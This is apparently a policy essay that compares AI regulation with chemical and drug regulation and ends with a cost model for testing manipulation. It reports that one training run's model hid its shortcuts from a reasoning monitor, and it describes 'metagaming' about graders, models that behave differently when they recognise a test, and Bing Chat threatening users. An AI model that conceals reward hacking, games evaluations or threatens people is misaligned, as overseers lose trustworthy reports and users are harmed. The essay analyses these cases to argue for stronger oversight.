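People who want licences for AI models usually point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Few writers have compared AI rules directly with TSCA or REACH. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a paper in favour of registers of AI models, cites a guide to REACH. A blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, imagines applying REACH's approach to AI uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Companies would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share the cost of collecting data. The post calls this a thought experiment and warns that the data might lose value over time and that different systems might need very different data. It covers REACH's design but not the weak dossiers that companies later filed.

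### What the two industries share

AI developers, like chemical makers, hold most of the evidence about their products. Creager writes that chemical companies routinely used the EPA's duty to protect business secrets to keep health data from the public. AI developers often don't need a legal argument to withhold evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, although it had promised such disclosures at a summit in Seoul a year earlier. Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release, so evidence existed, but outsiders could not examine it.

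The law can discourage companies from withholding evidence. Under EU product liability rules, a court can presume that a technically complex product was defective and caused the harm if the person suing shows that both are likely. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) predicts that this rule will affect AI in particular, because the manufacturer then has to disprove both. But the rule helps only people who already suspect that an AI system harmed them.

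Under TSCA, a company that could sell a chemical untested had little to gain from a toxicity test and a lot to lose. AI developers have a similar reason not to look for dangers in their models. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. However, a capability evaluation can also help to sell a model. Customers can see from a high score on a hacking test that the model is good at programming, whereas evidence that a chemical damages the liver does not help to sell it. The comparison with TSCA therefore fits manipulation or emotional dependence better than cyberattacks, since a developer gains little from proving that its chatbot manipulates people.

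Products already in use can escape review in both fields. Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that, after release, European law does not give developers of general-purpose models without "systemic risk" a monitoring duty comparable to the one for riskier models, or require them to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models.

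This gap should do less damage in AI than it did under TSCA. Many of the 62,000 older chemicals stayed on sale for decades, but developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule that covered only new models would soon apply to most AI use. The main exception is downloadable models, which people can keep running after the developer replaces them. Developers can also dispute what counts as new or important enough to test. Fortune reported that OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o but published no safety report for it because the company did not consider it a "frontier model".

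### Models change faster than the studies

The National Toxicology Program's results on MCHM will still hold in fifty years, but test results for one version of an AI model may not hold for another, because further training can change the model's behaviour considerably. A developer that relies on results from an earlier version is in effect using read-across. Chemists who do this can at least compare the structures of the two molecules, and they have decades of data on which structures cause which harms.

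Some harms also take longer to appear than a model stays in use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that dependence on an AI companion and the loss of skills people no longer practise build up over months, so a fixed test of a model's answers before release cannot detect them.

A developer could replace its model a dozen times in the seven years the EPA is allowed for dealing with one chemical. This speed weakens the case for requiring long studies before release, but it strengthens the case for giving developers the burden of proof, because a regulator that had to prove harm would nearly always finish too late. A better way to study slow harms is to follow the same users from one model to the next, which developers are well placed to do. Few companies seem to plan for this. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with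 the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

### Fewer standard tests and fewer producers

Chemical companies know how to run a 90-day animal study when one is required, and regulators know how to interpret the results, but a developer required to prove that its model could not manipulate a whole society would have no accepted method for doing so. This weakens the case for keeping a model off the market until its developer has proved it safe, because even a harmless model might never be allowed on the market.

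AI and chemicals differ less than they appear to, because toxicology also lacked accepted tests for some harms, and companies could comply by testing only for the harms on the legal list. The same could happen in AI. Casper and colleagues observe that developers can easily train a model not to make openly hateful statements, but that such models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different groups. They also cite research finding that many supposed tests of harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was. Developers should therefore have to report both their test results and the risks their tests do not cover.

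The small number of leading AI developers makes the burden much easier to enforce. ECHA receives thousands of dossiers a year and can check the quality of only a small share. If ten AI developers each released five major models a year, a regulator would have 50 to examine and could check every one. It would not need the very large penalties that make up for rare inspections.

Concentration has drawbacks too. A few companies fund much of the research and employ many of the people who understand the most capable models. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. A regulator may struggle to find experts who have never worked for the companies it regulates. Cheaper training methods could also let many smaller developers build dangerous models, which would make it harder to check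 every model.

### When a model learns from the measure

An AI model can learn to do well on a measure without getting any safer, and its developer may not intend this. This differs from chemical testing, where a rat's liver does not react to what a regulator chooses to measure.

Google found an example in one of its own training runs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. According to the safety report that Cheng quotes, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%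 to 36.4%.

Anyone who had monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the problem was shrinking. If the 26% increase means that the model took 126 shortcuts for every 100 it had taken at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to

126 × 0.364 ≈ 46.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment did not contribute to any product and was too small to show much about how strong the effect would be elsewhere. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

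OpenAI also found that models had begun to reason more about how people grade or oversee them, which it calls "metagaming". OpenAI says this is harmless in itself, but a model would need the ability to metagame to get around monitoring, and metagaming may stop showing up in the written reasoning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a more encouraging report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's experience suggests checking such improvements against the finished work, because a model that has stopped mentioning its shortcuts may still be taking them.

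The nearest chemical parallel is substitution, as when companies replaced BPA with the similar bisphenol S. The parallel is imperfect because the companies chose the substitute, while the model became less open without anyone at Google choosing that.

This difference weakens any rule that lets a developer release a model once it has passed a fixed test. It also strengthens the case for putting the burden on developers, because only they know what they rewarded and penalised in training. A regulator could require them to disclose this with their results and to let outsiders run tests that the model has never seen.

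### Would drug-style approval work?

The strictest way to put the burden on developers would be to make them get permission before releasing a model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can go ahead. Because the regulator can refuse, the company has a reason to test more thoroughly than it otherwise would. A drug company also expects to bring more products to the same regulator, so it has a reason to keep a good reputation with that regulator.

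Carpenter and Ezell argue that this system works for medicines because of conditions that the most capable AI models do not yet meet:

| Condition | Medicines | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | Other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes the risk |
| Known harms with measurable probabilities | Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades | Nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone say how likely they are |
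| Tests that the regulator can observe | Companies register trials, and hospitals and outside scientists take part | Developers run many tests in private and document them inconsistently |
| Products that are hard to sell without approval | Insurers and doctors help to keep unapproved drugs out | Large training runs need a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide, but developers could work in countries with weaker rules |

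Approval before release can also come too late for AI. A drug that fails its trials can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves could copy an AI model before its release.

Tests may also fail to cover the disaster that happens. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to provoke a model into misbehaving with the stress tests that regulators use for banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

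Carpenter and Ezell themselves say that AI could come to meet these conditions. Drug regulation also began with lighter rules. The US law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but companies could sell most of them without approval. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 Congress required proof that they worked. Regulators also learned to use early signs of success, such as a shrinking tumour, when waiting to count deaths would have taken too long. Lighter AI rules could produce similar knowledge.

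Supporters of introducing an approval system now can answer that regulators may not have decades to learn about AI. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the worst harms could create conditions that are hard to escape, and that this may justify stricter rules from the start. But officials would still need some basis for approving or rejecting a model. Without good indicators of catastrophic risk, they might approve dangerous models because they had passed irrelevant tests, and the public might take the approval as proof of safety.

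Some of the conditions have improved since 2024. The EU now uses computing power to help identify the models with the strictest duties, and a few outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The lack of good indicators remains the strongest objection to requiring approval. It is a weaker objection to requiring evidence, because a regulator can collect data from companies without certifying safety, as ECHA does for chemicals under REACH.

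Drug regulation also shows the danger of accepting promises of later evidence. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies. A company that can already sell its product has less reason to finish the research, even in one of the most closely regulated industries.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

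When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI in 2024, he said that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Others asked for strong evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues reply that available evidence is a poor guide to the size of a risk, because researchers study what they can measure, companies choose what to disclose, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. Nine successful launches preceded the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

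Casper and colleagues mainly propose treating substantive rules and process rules differently. Substantive rules limit what a developer can do with its AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to assess risks, report incidents or let outsiders test its models. They accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce more evidence. They list 15 such process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

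TSCA's record on test orders strongly supports this part of the argument, because it shows that a risk can go unmeasured for decades when the law requires evidence of the risk before anyone has to test for it.

The chemical record gives less support to their claim that process rules impose little burden. They say the downside of a registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork, and note that the leading AI developers have already promised to do risk assessments. REACH is largely a process law in their sense, yet companies complain about its cost and it has required many animal studies. REACH also shows that evidence does not automatically lead to action, since European authorities were slow to restrict even chemicals they had found unsafe.

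After the veto, Newsom asked for the study that became Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. It defends evidence-based policy but counts history, simulations and attempts to break a model's safeguards as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to balance AI's benefits against its material risks. They recommend that developers publish more about their models and that independent experts check that information, an approach they call "trust but verify". They also support systems for reporting harm and protection for whistleblowers.

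The California report recommends several of the same measures as its critics, so the two sides agree on much of what governments should do now. Casper and colleagues are suspicious of some calls for evidence, and criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and others for not listing five authors' ties to companies. The article later included a general note about unlisted affiliations. Conflicts of interest are a reason to examine an argument closely, but they do not make it wrong.

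Neither side fully settles what should happen to a model while the evidence is missing. A rule that requires a study can allow the model to be sold, keep it off the market, or allow only some uses until the study is finished.

### Harmful manipulation under four defaults

Harmful manipulation is a useful test of these choices because developers can measure it in single conversations but not across a society. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the model for manipulation but tested safeguards against misuse only for cyberattacks and weapons.

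Suppose a new model will earn $10 million a week for 30 weeks, until its successor replaces it. A proper trial with volunteers costs $2 million, takes six weeks and has a 10% chance of a bad result, which would require the developer to add safeguards that reduce the model's earnings by $2.5 million a week. The developer could instead have a computer count manipulative phrases in transcripts, which costs $0.1 million, takes a day and will almost certainly find nothing that requires action. Google's experiments suggest that the count would also be a poor measure of the model's influence.

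A developer that cares only about profit would make these choices:

| Default | Most profitable choice | Expected earnings | Cost to the developer if the risk proves small |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data and no restriction | Skip the trial | $300 million | Nothing |
| Data required before release | Submit the phrase count | $299.9 million | $0.1 million, or $62 million for a proper trial |
| Data required and audited | Run the trial before release | $231 million | $63 million |
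| Limits until audited data arrive | Release with limits and run the trial at once | $282 million | $12 million |

If a lack of data means no restriction, the developer would lose $8 million on average by running the trial while selling the model: $2 million for the trial, and an expected $6 million from the 10% chance of having to pay for safeguards during the remaining 24 weeks. It can avoid this loss without cheating by not running the trial. This default has no downside if the model is harmless, but if the model is manipulative, people will use it for all 30 weeks without safeguards.

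**Data required before release.** A proper trial delays the model by six weeks, which costs the developer $60 million in lost sales, 30 times the price of the trial. The developer therefore has a strong reason to submit the phrase count instead, much as chemical companies submitted poor waivers under REACH. It could also run a real trial on a topic where the chatbot is unlikely to do well, which in Google's experiments would have been health. Starting the trial before the model was finished would shorten the delay, but the developer would then have to show that later training had not changed the result.

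**Data required and audited.** Suppose an audit costs $1 million and auditors reject every inadequate study before release, so the developer has to run the proper trial. The government could employ the auditors, or it could license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from them, as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes. Developers might look for the most lenient private regulator, so the government would have to withdraw licences from regulators that approve bad studies. Even honest auditors could miss a model that behaved better because it recognised the trial. If the model is harmless, this default is the most expensive, and the public waits six weeks for a useful product.

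The developer can release the model at once, but must block mass-produced political messages and restrict long emotional conversations until it finishes the trial. If these limits cost $1.5 million a week, a developer that never runs the trial would lose $45 million over 30 weeks. One that starts the trial immediately would lose $18 million: $9 million from the limits during the trial, $3 million for the trial and audit, and $6 million on average for safeguards. The limits work like the extra tenfold factor for pesticides, because the developer can remove them by supplying the missing study.

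The limits have to cost the developer at least $375,000 a week, which is under 4% of its earnings. Otherwise, it would do better to accept them permanently and skip the trial. They also need audits, or the developer would submit the phrase count to have them lifted. The limits restrict some harmless activity, such as a small charity's campaign or a lonely person's conversations, even if the model turns out to be safe.

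Keeping the model off the market costs the developer $51 million more on average than releasing it with limits. The extra protection lasts for the six weeks of the trial. If the limits prevent half of the harm that a manipulative model would do, waiting is worth the extra cost only if such a model would do more than

51 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 × 6) = $170 million

of harm a week. That seems high for harm that builds up slowly, but might be low in the weeks before a national election. A regulator could therefore use limits for most of the year and require audited data before release when an election is close.

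None of these trials would show how well the model could help someone manipulate a whole society. If the limits stayed until the developer had ruled out this risk, the regulator might never lift them, even if the model was safe. The regulator could instead lift them in stages as the developer gave outside researchers access to data on real influence campaigns, and restore them if the researchers found the model was making those campaigns more effective.
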